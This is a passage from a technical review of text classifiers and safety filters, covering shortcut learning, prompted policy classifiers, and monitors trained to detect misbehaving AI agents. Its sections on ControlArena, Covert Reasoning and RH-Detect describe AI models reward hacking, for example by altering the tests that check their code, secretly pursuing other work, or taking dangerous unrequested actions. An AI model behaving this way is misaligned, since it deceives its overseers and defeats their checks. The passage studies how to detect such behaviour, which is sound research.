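φ_i = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S ranges over every set of the other words, |S| is the number of words in the set, and v(S) is the classifier's probability of spam when its input contains only those words. The result is the average change in that probability from adding word i, over all orders in which the words could be added.

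An invented email of two words shows how this works:

| Words shown | Probability of spam |
|---|---|
| none | 0.40 |
| "free" | 0.90 |
| "security" | 0.10 |
| "free" and "security" | 0.30 |

Adding "free" raises the probability by 0.50 if it comes first and by 0.20 if it comes second, so its credit is the average, 0.35. Adding "security" lowers the probability by 0.30 if it comes first and by 0.60 if it comes second, so its credit is −0.45. The credits add up to −0.10, the difference in probability between showing both words and showing neither. A real email has too many sets of words to try them all, so the software estimates the credits by hiding groups of words.

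Bobe and colleagues show SHAP results only for the Gemma model trained on all three collections, and for a few emails they selected. Gemma classified a computer security newsletter as legitimate, although it was labelled spam. "Security" and "Industry News" pushed the prediction towards legitimate and outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". In two scams it classified correctly, words such as "MONEY", "Opportunity" and "transaction" pushed the prediction towards spam. The researchers conclude that Gemma had learned to treat a formal, professional style as a sign of legitimacy, and they attribute this to the corporate emails in the Enron corpus.

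SHAP provides causal evidence in a narrow sense, since it measures how the classifier's output changes when words are removed. But removing words leaves fragments unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier may handle these differently from complete emails. SHAP also assigns credit to single words. "Security" could matter because it sounds professional, because it often appears in legitimate newsletters, or because of the words around it. SHAP can't distinguish between these explanations or show which training emails led the model to use the word.

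The researchers could have tested Gemma's supposed bias toward formal writing more directly by rewriting scams in a professional style to see whether Gemma missed them, much as others reworded malicious prompts to test probes. They could also have retrained Gemma without the Enron emails to see whether the bias disappeared. They show no SHAP results for Llama or Mistral, so SHAP can't explain the differences between the three models either.

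Islam and Surdeanu tested whether LEG depended on particular words by masking the ones it had marked as unsafe. They trained LEG on WildGuardMix and tested it on another dataset, AEGIS2.0. F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.70 with one word masked and to 0.47 with three. They didn't mask random words for comparison, but a drop this large suggests that LEG's classifications often depended on a few words. Those words aren't necessarily a shortcut, because a request for help stealing personal data may no longer be harmful without the word "steal".

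They also compared the words SHAP credited for a similar classifier's decisions with the words GPT-4o-mini had labelled as unsafe. On WildGuardMix, the two matched with an F1 of only 0.33 to 0.40. SHAP may have misjudged which words the classifier used, or the classifier may have used the wrong ones.

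## Classifiers that are told the category in words

Most of the classifiers described so far have a fixed set of labels. The safety filter that Islam and Surdeanu tested with four types of harm left out can only output "safe" or "unsafe", and its operator cannot specify what counts as unsafe. Other classifiers receive a written description of the category together with the text, so the operator can write a new description to detect a new category without changing the model.

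Such a classifier is usually a language model whose input contains a criterion, such as "The user wants help with a cyberattack", followed by a text and an instruction to answer yes or no. The model scores every possible next token, and a softmax over the scores for "yes" and "no" gives the probability of "yes".

When a classifier's input includes a description of the category, that description affects the result, so the model can use what it learned during pretraining about a category such as cyberattacks. Class names don't have this effect in a classifier with a classification head. Fine-tuning can make the model better at using the description, but it can also teach the model to ignore it.

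### From single sentences to written policies

In 2019, Yin and colleagues proposed an early version of this idea, an entailment method that checks whether a text implies a sentence such as "The previous text is about politics". To add a category, the user writes another sentence. This works well for topics, but rules about harmful content often need definitions and exceptions that don't fit in one sentence.

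Meta's Llama Guard (2023) takes a list of harm definitions in its prompt. Meta fine-tuned it on several harms, and it also worked on criteria absent from training, as Martin and Roger (2026) note in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* Later filters differ in how they receive the rules. According to Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, Llama Guard 3 receives the full list at once and names the rules a text breaks. Google's ShieldGemma receives one rule at a time and answers yes or no.

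Putting the criterion in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a fine-tuned model will use it. Suppose every training example has the criterion "The user wants help with a cyberattack". Because the criterion never changes, it can't help the model predict which examples are positive. A model that applies whatever criterion it receives and a model that always looks for cyberattacks can have the same training loss, and they differ only when the criterion changes.

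When a model has to answer several questions about the same text, it needs to use the wording of each question to answer well. In the emotion experiment by Fabozzi and colleagues, the models had to score each phrase separately for every named emotion, so they couldn't do well by ignoring the names. On average, the larger model did almost as well on an emotion left out of training as on one included in it. Training on emotions alone also improved the models' ratings of how positive and how intense a phrase was.

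### Training on cyber harm and testing on AI agents

Martin and Roger studied how a model trained on one question handles another. They fine-tuned three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters, using small added matrices. In their one-token training, the model receives the criterion and the text as input, and the loss depends only on its answer, "1" or "0".

They used five datasets, each with its own question:

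| Dataset | Texts | Question, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber harm | 50,000 synthetic conversations | Is the user seeking help with a cyberattack, fraud or similar harm? |
| Chemical harm | 50,000 synthetic conversations | Is the user seeking help with chemical weapons? |
| IMDB | 25,000 film reviews | Is the review positive? |
| ControlArena | 4,000 records of AI agents doing computer tasks | Did the agent do something dangerous that the user hadn't requested? |
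| Covert Reasoning | 1,500 answers to biology questions, with the model's reasoning | Was the model secretly working on an unrelated problem? |

The main test was on ControlArena, which has four settings. Martin and Roger used two for training and kept two for testing. They then compared a model trained on ControlArena with models trained on the other datasets, measuring how much of the possible improvement each one achieved:

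share recovered = (AUC after other training − AUC before) / (AUC after ControlArena training − AUC before)

Training on cyber harm recovered 75% of the improvement from training on ControlArena. For example, if training on ControlArena raised AUC from 0.80 to 0.92, training on cyber harm would raise it to 0.89. The cyber dataset contains conversations in which a user asks for something harmful, while ControlArena contains long records in which the agent itself misbehaves, so both the texts and the question changed between training and testing.

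Cyber harm, the training task most similar to ControlArena, helped the most. This suggests that the model learned more than the answer format, since training on film reviews taught it that too. Format practice may still matter in some cases, as training on film reviews worked surprisingly well on Covert Reasoning. Martin and Roger attribute this partly to the untrained model's badly calibrated scores. But raising or lowering every score by the same amount can't change AUC, so the reviews must also have changed how the model ranked the texts.

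The 75% figure is a share of the improvement gained by training on ControlArena. That training used a few thousand examples at most, compared with about 50,000 for cyber harm, and they came from different settings than the test. A large training set from the test settings would probably have produced a bigger improvement, making the recovered share smaller.

Adding cyber examples to the ControlArena training data also helped, and performance on ControlArena was still improving at 14 cyber examples for every ControlArena one. Paraphrasing the question or changing the answers from "1" and "0" to "yes" and "no" didn't affect the gains. The gains also carried over to a version of the task in which the model reasons before answering, where cyber training raised the smallest model's AUC from 0.84 to 0.94.

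### Overflowing: a narrow question, a broad answer

Martin and Roger also found cases in which the model inferred its task from the training data instead of the prompt. They call one of these cases "overflowing". They trained a model on cyber harm with a question that covered only cyberattacks. The model then also leaned towards "yes" on requests involving chemical harm and misinformation, although the correct answer was "no".

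The training data can explain this, since they contained harmful cyber requests and acceptable ones but no other kinds of harm. "Is this a cyberattack?" and "Is this harmful?" therefore had the same answer for almost every example, so the model could classify the examples correctly without learning the narrower rule.

In most of the other cases, the unseen category belongs to the positive class and the classifier misses it, which lowers recall. With overflowing, the unseen category belongs to the negative class and the classifier flags it, which lowers precision. Martin and Roger report how strongly the model leaned towards "yes", not its precision, but an invented example shows the effect. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 requests, of which 500 involve cyberattacks, 300 involve other harms and 9,200 are harmless:

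| Classifier | Cyberattacks flagged | Other harms flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the narrow question | 450 | 15 | 92 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Overflows | 450 | 240 | 92 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

Both classifiers would get the same score on a test set of only cyberattacks and harmless requests. To detect overflowing, researchers have to include texts that are harmful in other ways.

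An operator who wants to block every kind of harm might welcome this behaviour, and it would count as success in a leave-one-category-out test. But it makes the 75% result harder to interpret, because a model that had learned to flag anything harmful could do well on ControlArena without using the new question. Testing the cyber-trained model on ControlArena with the old cyber question would help to show whether the new question mattered, but Martin and Roger report no such test.

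### Sticking: a new question, the old answer

The other failure, "sticking", occurs when the question changes completely but the texts stay similar. After training a model to detect harm, Martin and Roger gave it the same kind of conversations and asked "Is the user French?" It still leaned towards "yes" on the harmful ones. The model had answered correctly before fine-tuning, so it had the necessary knowledge.

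Sticking can make a classifier useless for its new purpose, even if it still detects its original category well. Suppose a classifier trained to detect harm is told to flag French users but still flags exactly the users who make harmful requests. If 10% of users are French, and half of French users and half of everyone else make harmful requests, then recall and the false positive rate are both 50%. Because the two are equal, precision is just the share of users who are French, 10%, and AUC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

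Martin and Roger relate both failures to shortcut learning. In sticking, the shortcut is the entire old task, which the model performs whenever a text looks like the ones it trained on. They believe the problem did not appear on ControlArena because its records look so different from the cyber conversations. If so, the risk is greatest when an operator wants a new label for the kind of text the model trained on, which is probably a common reason to change the question.

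Fine-tuning on other hate speech datasets made the model of Edman and colleagues worse at three tasks. This may be partly because the datasets define hate speech differently. The model had also seen many similar posts paired with other questions, and may have kept answering those questions instead of the new ones.

### Instruction training after classification

To reduce both failures, Martin and Roger trained the model further on general instructions, such as requests to explain or write something. They took the requests from a public dataset and had the original Qwen3 model write new responses, so that the training wouldn't teach the model an unfamiliar style.

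Mixing these instruction examples with the classification examples worked badly because the training loss is an average over tokens. A classification example contributes one token, while an instruction response contributes about 4,000. With 3,000 classification examples and 200,000 instruction examples, classification accounts for only 3,000 of about 800 million tokens, so it has almost no influence on the average.

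Finishing the classification training before starting the instruction training solved the problem. At all three model sizes, the result on ControlArena was about as good as with classification training alone. Giving the classification tokens 125 times their normal weight also helped in a test on the smallest model.

Instruction training largely corrected overflowing and reduced sticking, while performance on the original cyber task fell only slightly. This is probably because the right response to a general instruction depends on what the instruction says, so the model has to use its prompt again. Alternatively, because the responses came from the original model, training on them may have moved the model back towards its earlier behaviour. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it demonstrates the failures on only a few questions and one family of models.

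### One question, six sources of reward hacking

Researchers can also ask a classifier the same question about texts from a new source. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested this on reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without really doing it. For example, a model can fill a letter of recommendation with superlatives if the grader counts positive words, or change the test for its code so that it always passes.

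*RH-Detect* combines 11 public datasets, and Quan and colleagues used six of them for this experiment. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to answer with one token, training it on five datasets at a time and testing it on the one left out, repeating each training run three times. The table compares the average AUC with that of the same model before fine-tuning.

| Source left out | Test cases | AUC before fine-tuning | AUC after fine-tuning on the others |
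|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 334 | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Jozdien | 1,605 | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| Matonski | 100 | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| MALT | 419 | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| TRACE | 517 | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 2,046 | 0.869 | 0.729 |
| Average of the six | | 0.859 | 0.895 |

Training improved AUC on five of the six sources, but the average gain depends on one of them, Jozdien. Across the other five sources, AUC fell by an average of 0.005. The gain on TRACE is about as large as the variation between training runs.

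Two of the tests involve new types of behaviour as well as new sources. Of the six sources, only Countdown contains reward tampering, in which the model alters the code that checks its answer, and only MALT contains examples that Quan and colleagues classify as deception. AUC rose on both, so the detector could recognise behaviour that no training example showed, though reward tampering was already easy to detect before training.

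Quan and colleagues don't identify the cause of the drop on School of Reward Hacks, but it may be how the sources were built. Most tasks in School of Reward Hacks have two answers, one honest and one hacking, so the label can't be predicted from the task alone. In four of the other five sources, the honest and hacking examples are separate records, often with different tasks. With School of Reward Hacks left out, no more than 100 of the 2,354 training examples could have had a counterpart with the opposite label. A detector could then have learned which tasks tend to go with hacking, which doesn't help when every task appears with both labels. Training only on paired examples would test this explanation.

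A different training method avoided the drop. Quan and colleagues had the model reason about each case and state a probability p that the case was reward hacking. They trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 for hacking and 0 otherwise. AUC on School of Reward Hacks rose by 0.018, but the gain was not statistically significant and came from a single training run.

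The probabilities also got worse after one-token training, even though the ranking improved. The negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, averaged over the six sources, rose from 0.55 to 1.37. This measure heavily penalises confident mistakes, so some errors had become much more confident. An operator who used these probabilities to choose which cases to review could be badly misled.

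Changing the format reduced performance more than changing the source. *RH-Detect* also includes multiple-choice questions, in which the detector judges a selected answer instead of a long response. Training on free-form responses lowered AUC on multiple-choice questions from 0.587 to 0.445, and training on multiple-choice questions lowered AUC on free-form responses from 0.783 to 0.492. Each detector had an AUC of at least 0.997 on the format it was trained on.

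Without any training, larger models did better on the six sources. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which received only a description of the task, had an average AUC of 0.951, compared with 0.895 for the fine-tuned small model. Fine-tuning improved the small model, but it was not the best way to detect reward hacking from a new source.

### Safety filters with a new policy

Companies often need safety filters to enforce rules that the filters' developers never considered. A bank might want to stop its chatbot from disclosing confidential information or giving biased financial advice. Liu and colleagues tested whether existing filters can adapt when the operator replaces the policy in the prompt.

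One study compared five filters with general instruction-following models of similar size from the same families. One test used Aegis 2.0, a dataset of prompts whose harm categories resemble those that developers usually train filters on. The other used 2,333 prompts and a policy with eight categories of risk in financial services. In each test, the models received the policy for that dataset.

| Filter | Aegis: precision / recall | Finance: precision / recall | Finance: F1 | Finance: F1 of the general model |
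|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.81 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 0.93 / 0.66 | 0.80 / 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 0.86 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 0.88 / 0.81 | 0.78 / 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian, 8 billion | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.96 / 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Recall fell for all five filters. Precision fell for three and rose for two, but changes in precision are harder to interpret because the datasets may contain different shares of unsafe prompts. On the financial policy, four of the five general models had a higher F1 than the filters.

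The general models' scores also give a rough measure of how difficult each set of prompts is. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had an F1 of 0.83 on Aegis and 0.81 on finance, so the financial prompts were only slightly harder for it. The corresponding Llama Guard model fell from 0.77 to 0.65. Training on a particular set of harms therefore probably made Llama Guard worse at applying other rules.

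The filters missed violations most often when the rules were unlike those in common safety policies. Across seven models, including two that Liu and colleagues trained, the average miss rate was 57% for violations of impartiality in financial services and 54% for disclosing confidential information. It was 17% for personal data, which common safety policies also cover.

### Changing the policy during training

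Liu and colleagues suspected that filters learn to connect certain texts with certain verdicts without checking the policy. To prevent this, they vary the policy in two ways during training.

Some training examples use a policy with between one and five categories deleted and the rest renumbered, so a question about drugs might break rule 3 instead of rule 5. For other examples, a language model rewrote the policy to prohibit a text that had been acceptable. The question "Do you think it would be fine for humans to eat any animal?" is safe under the original policy but unsafe under a new rule on the ethical treatment of animals. The training data contain both versions, so the text alone no longer determines the label.

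The table shows the results for two small models. "Ordinary" means fine-tuning on Aegis with its original policy.

| Model | Training | Aegis: F1 | Finance: precision | Finance: recall | Finance: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | none | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | ordinary | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | varied policies | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
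| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | none | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | ordinary | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | varied policies | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Training with varied policies clearly helped Llama. For Gemma, it kept the gain on Aegis and avoided most of the loss on finance that ordinary training caused, but Gemma still did no better on finance than it had before fine-tuning.

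Duplicating the ordinary examples lowered Llama's recall on finance to 0.51, so the quantity of training data doesn't explain its improvement. Deleting categories raised recall to 0.64, with a precision of 0.98. Rewriting policies alone raised recall to 1.00 but cut precision to 0.50. The rewrites only turned safe examples into unsafe ones, so they probably taught the model to flag more texts in general. Some of the combined method's higher recall may have the same cause.

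The financial policy was also not completely unseen. Liu and colleagues kept it out of the training examples but used 800 other financial prompts as validation data while developing their method. This could have led them to make choices that improved results on the financial policy.

Ordinary training did the most damage when the model had to name the rule that a text broke. Llama's F1 on this task rose from 0.17 to 0.80 on Aegis but fell from 0.19 to 0.02 on finance. The two policies use the same codes, S1, S2 and so on, for different rules. A model that had memorised S1 as "violence" would stick to that meaning and give the wrong answer when S1 meant "confidential disclosure". Training on varied policies raised the finance score to 0.39, which suggests that memorised codes may have been part of the problem.

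### Added policies mostly help on similar policies

*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested how adding examples with written policies to the training data affects a filter with 0.6 billion parameters. The original training data contained no policies specific to an example. The filter learns from the same safety problem in several forms, such as a user's prompt, a conversation and a record of an AI agent's actions.

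Pham and colleagues took the policies for the added data from the training set of PolicyGuardBench, a dataset for detecting whether an agent broke a given policy. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| Test | What the filter judges | Without added policies | With added policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuardBench | an agent's actions, under a given policy | 64.78 | 70.26 |
| DynaBench | a conversation, under a given policy | 74.93 | 75.32 |
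| ATBench | an agent's actions, for general safety | 66.40 | 66.54 |

The filter improved by more than 5 points on PolicyGuardBench and by less than half a point on the other two benchmarks. One of those two, DynaBench, also supplies a new policy with each example, so the filter's score there should have risen more if the added data had taught it to apply written policies in general.

The size of the improvement is also hard to judge from F1 alone. If half of the examples in PolicyGuardBench were violations, a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of 67, slightly more than the filter scored without added policies.

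Other filters specialise even more narrowly. PolicyGuard-4B, trained to detect policy violations by agents, scored 87.59 on PolicyGuardBench and 72.00 on DynaBench, but only 7.05 on ATBench, even though ATBench also consists of agents' actions.

### Separating neighbouring categories

*Shieldstral* takes the idea of varying the question much further. Its filter has 3 billion parameters and answers one yes/no question about each text. The developers converted many public datasets into this form and added 4.4 million generated examples designed to separate similar categories. For instance, a language model rewrites a harmless text so that it encourages arson. The training data then pair the new text with a question about physical violence (answer "yes") and a question about a neighbouring category (answer "no").

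In the test with the separately designed list of categories, the negative examples break a neighbouring rule, such as one against kidnapping when the question is about physical violence. The false positive rate therefore measures something very close to overflowing.

*Shieldstral* reports precision, recall and accuracy on a validation set for these categories. Together they determine the share of positives, π, because accuracy is one minus the two kinds of error:

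accuracy = 1 − π(1 − recall) − π × recall × (1 − precision)/precision

For the model trained on public data, this gives 0.627 = 1 − 0.587π, so π is about 0.64. The formula used for debate topics then gives the false positive rate. The last column is the separation measure introduced there.

| Training | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | 0.908 | 0.460 | 0.08 | 1.3 |
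| Public and generated data | 0.759 | 0.950 | 0.53 | 1.6 |
| Merged model | 0.920 | 0.857 | 0.13 | 2.2 |

The generated examples raised F1 from 0.61 to 0.84, but much of the gain came from flagging more texts. The model caught 95% of violations and also flagged about half of the texts that broke only a neighbouring rule. Its ability to separate the two groups improved a little, though far less than the rise in F1 suggests.

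The merged model did much better. It is a kind of weighted average of the first two models' parameters, with a small contribution from a general instruction-following model. Combining a strict model with a lenient one seems to have mattered more than including the general model, which raised F1 by only 0.2 points when added to the second model alone.

On the final test set, the merged filter had an F1 of 0.913. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which has about seven times as many parameters and reasons about the policy before answering, scored 0.941.

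### When a dedicated classifier is still better

A model that can accept any policy isn't necessarily the best choice for a policy that stays the same. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can outperform these models. It gives no figures for the comparison, but the claim is plausible because labelled examples can settle borderline cases that a written rule leaves open, as they did for violent attacks of type "Unknown".

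In its own test, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if the model's answer was right for every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 46.3% of the texts right, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from. The scores are low partly because the scoring is strict. If a model were 93% accurate on each of ten policies and its errors were independent, it would get only 48% of the texts right on all ten.

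Reasoning about a policy is also slow and expensive, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its internal version of the model examines. The system can't detect texts that these classifiers pass over, because the larger model never receives them. If the small classifiers select 45% of the texts in a new category and the larger model recognises 90% of those, the system's recall is 0.45 × 0.90, or about 41%. Rewriting the larger model's policy cannot raise recall above 45%.

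## Experiments in which the misleading cue is known in advance

Researchers can choose a misleading cue before training a classifier, change how often it appears with each label, and measure the effect on the scores. In most of the cases above, they instead trained the classifier first and looked for misleading cues afterwards, for example by listing the words that most influenced its output.

### Balancing the cue words in an argument test

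*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) uses a dataset of short arguments. Each item has a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions, and the task is to pick the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

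In the best of 20 runs, BERT picked the right one of two assumptions in 77% of the items, three points below people with no training in the task. The researchers were suspicious because the task requires knowledge of things like search engines and monopolies, which the dataset doesn't supply. They found that "not" was more common in the right assumptions. When only one of the two assumptions contained "not", picking that one gave the right answer 61% of the time.

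BERT still reached 71% when it received only the two assumptions, without the claim or the reason. Nobody can judge an argument from the assumptions alone, so the score must come from cues in them. But this doesn't prove that BERT relied on the same cues when it received the whole argument.

To test that, Niven and Kao added a copy of each test item with the claim negated, which makes the other assumption the right one. For example, when the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right assumption is that all other search engines redirect to it. Every assumption is then right once and wrong once, so no word in the assumptions can predict the answer. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%, the same as guessing.

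If BERT still scored its typical 71% on the original items, an average of 50% implies that it scored about 29% on the negated ones. If it only lacked the relevant knowledge, it would guess and score near chance. To score that far below chance, it would have to be choosing the same assumption whatever the claim was.

### Why inspecting a classifier is weaker evidence

Inspection can show that a cue is available or that it correlates with certain outputs, but a classifier may get the same information from something else. The data alone can also mislead. Eisenstein (2022) shows in *Informativeness and Invariance* that a word can correlate with a label even if changing the word would never change the correct label.

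In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested whether classifiers use the cues that correlate with a label. In pairs of sentences labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, they found ten cues that each predicted one label. They then had GPT-4o remove each cue while keeping the meaning, and checked whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. By this test, BERT used nine of the cues and RoBERTa used six. Neither model measurably relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although its odds ratio with the associated label was 10.

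For film reviews, the same test confirmed none of 13 sentiment cues. The classifier may still have used sentiment words, because the edits had to preserve the sentiment and so may often have replaced one such word with another.

Inspecting a classifier's most influential words can also exaggerate a cue's importance. *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification* (Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues, 2023) studied a BERT classifier that distinguishes texts written in German from texts translated into German from Spanish. Earlier work had found Spanish place names among the classifier's most influential words. Masking names in the training and test data lowered accuracy only from 92% to 89%. The software that located the names found only 42% of names in a separate check, so the true effect may be larger. But a model that received only parts of speech, not the words themselves, still reached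 78% accuracy.

### Planted style cues and two kinds of classifier

Almost all the classifiers described so far are discriminative, meaning they learn the probability of a label given a text. A generative classifier learns the probability of a text given a label. To classify a review as positive or negative, it calculates the probability of the review given each label and chooses the label that gives the higher probability. Some researchers, working mostly with images, have argued that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts.

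Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, added a misleading cue to SST-2, a dataset of positive and negative sentences from film reviews. They had a language model rewrite the sentences in either Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English. In the most extreme training set, 90% of positive sentences were in slang and 90% of negative ones were in Shakespearean English. They assigned the styles at random in the test set.

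The test set has four groups, one for each combination of sentiment and style. In two of them, the style is the one that usually went with the opposite sentiment in training. After training on the 90% data, the generative classifier, based on GPT-2, had near-zero accuracy on its worst group, while BERT, the discriminative classifier, had about 27% on its worst group. Guessing would give 50%, so both relied on style, the generative classifier more than BERT.

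The researchers report an overall accuracy of about 90% for both models. This figure can't come from a test with four groups of equal size, because with zero accuracy on one group, overall accuracy could be at most 75%.

They also used CivilComments, the dataset of online comments from *WILDS*, in which mentions of eight identity groups correlate with toxicity. These cues occur naturally in the comments, and the test data aren't balanced to remove them. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent on its worst combination of group and label. The last row shows a discriminative GPT-2 classifier, which reads the text first and then predicts the label.

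| Classifier | Small, no pretraining | Large, no pretraining | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 38.1 | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| GPT-2, generative | 0.0 | 36.7 | 32.8 |
| GPT-2, label after text | 3.8 | 54.0 | 40.6 |

The zero is not evidence of a demographic shortcut. The small generative model had an accuracy of 88.6% and a weighted F1 of 0.833. A classifier that labelled every comment harmless would get exactly these scores if 88.6% of comments were harmless:

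weighted F1 = 0.886 × (2 × 0.886)/(1 + 0.886) ≈ 0.83

It almost certainly flagged nothing, so it missed toxic comments about every group.

BERT and GPT-2 differ in structure and pretraining as well as in how they classify, so comparing the two GPT-2 rows is fairer. In those rows, the generative version did worse at every size. Kasa and colleagues found the same pattern in small networks of nearly equal size trained on artificial numerical data. But the generative network also fell to near-random performance when they added irrelevant noise, so its weakness isn't limited to shortcuts.

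Generative classifiers don't avoid shortcuts in general. One likely reason is that predicting a whole text from its label requires learning everything that goes with the label, including the text's style, while a discriminative classifier can ignore whatever it doesn't need to choose the label.

### Averaging over altered versions of a text

If users know the cue, they may be able to cancel its effect without retraining the classifier. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, do this in four steps:

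1. The user names the cue and lists its possible values, such as "man" and "woman".
2. A second model, or a simple rule, produces one version of the text for each value and leaves everything else unchanged.
3. The classifier gives a probability for each version.
4. The method takes a weighted average of these probabilities.

In one of the two tasks, models read a biography and decide whether the person is an attorney or a paralegal. In the training data, 95% of attorneys are men and 95% of paralegals are women. If gender and job description are otherwise unrelated, a well-trained classifier multiplies the odds of "paralegal" by 0.95/0.05 = 19 for a woman and divides them by 19 for a man.

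Suppose the job description alone makes one person 80% likely to be a paralegal and another 20% likely:

| Job description alone | Version about a man | Version about a woman | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 99% | 58% |
| 20% | 1% | 83% | 42% |

If the first person is a man and the second a woman, the classifier ranks them in the wrong order, at 17% and 83%. The averages restore the right order, but they are closer to 50% than they should be. Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any fixed weights produce the same AUC as the best classifier that ignores the cue. They also try weighting each version by the probability of its text under the language model, and use automatic checks to choose between these weights and equal ones.

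In the other task, models judge whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and the cue is a sentence at the end giving the user's opinion. In the training data, the user calls 95% of the wrong solutions and 5% of the right ones incorrect.

The researchers fine-tuned six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on each task, then reversed the cue in the test data. The table gives average AUC for models trained to predict only the label. The last column shows results for models trained on data in which the cue was unrelated to the label.

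| Task | Cue as in training | Cue reversed | Cue reversed, averaged | Cue reversed, balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions | 0.964 | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Occupations | 0.992 | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

When the cue was reversed, the maths models ranked a correct solution above a wrong one only 8% of the time. Averaging closed 84% of the gap to balanced training on maths and all of it on occupations. When the models had also learned to predict the input text, averaging did at least as well as balanced training on maths (0.725 against 0.688) and nearly as well on occupations (0.930 against 0.938).

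Predictions can rank examples well and still classify many of them wrongly at a fixed threshold. On maths, the averaged predictions of the label-only models were right 52% of the time at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 72% after balanced training. Averaging also worsens the ranking when the cue is still reliable, reducing the maths AUC from 0.964 to 0.676.

Fine-tuning wasn't the only source of the maths shortcut. Before any fine-tuning, the models' AUC with the cue reversed was 0.113, so they already tended to agree with the user. On occupations, the AUC with the cue reversed fell from 0.762 before fine-tuning to 0.378 after, which is clearer evidence that the training data created the dependence on the cue.

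### Removing phrases that give away a tribunal's decision

Researchers can also remove a cue from real texts. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that predict the outcomes of UK employment tribunal claims from summaries of published judgments. Judges write the judgments after deciding the claims, so phrases such as "claimant failed to" can reveal the result.

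The researchers' best interpretable classifier was a simple one based on 5,000 three-word phrases, not a fine-tuned language model. They had a language model pick out the 200 phrases that revealed the outcome, then tested their effect in three ways. The table gives macro F1 in percent over three outcomes (win, loss and other).

| Phrases available | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 giveaway phrases | 56.1 |
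| All in training, giveaways removed from the test | 60.9 |
| Giveaways removed from training and test | 61.6 |

A classifier given only the giveaway phrases scores higher than legal experts working from the same summaries, who reached about 51. Yet removing those phrases from the test lowers the score by only 1.4 points, and retraining recovers half of that, so the other phrases evidently carry much of the same information. Similarly, the performance of Fomin's probes barely dropped when the features with low retention scores were removed.

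The list of giveaway phrases is unreliable. When a law professor checked a sample of 30 phrases, the language model's choices matched the professor's only 53% of the time. One supposed giveaway, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of a type of claim, which a lawyer would know before the hearing. Other phrases that reveal the outcome may have stayed in the data, so the small drop doesn't prove that the classifier depends little on hindsight.

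### A causal test for unseen categories

These experiments change a cue but keep the same categories. They show that a classifier can depend on a cue so heavily that its performance falls below chance when the cue reverses. But a new category may lack the cue or share it with the familiar categories, rather than reverse it. The classifier may also fail for other reasons, such as strictness, missing knowledge or a different definition of the label. Even the experiment that removed function words from arguments, which tested models on unseen datasets, did not establish why the models failed.

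A causal test would combine balancing with a leave-one-category-out test. For hate speech, the cue could be the names of groups. Researchers would balance it by adding harmless posts about each group in the training data until its name was equally common in hateful and harmless posts. They would then train four classifiers, with the category present or left out and with the cue balanced or not, and test them all on the same posts. The effect of the cue is the difference between two losses:

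effect of the cue = loss from leaving the category out, cue unbalanced − loss from leaving it out, cue balanced

Here are two invented results:

| Training data | Recall, category in training | Recall, category left out | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue unbalanced | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Cue balanced, result A | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Cue balanced, result B | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

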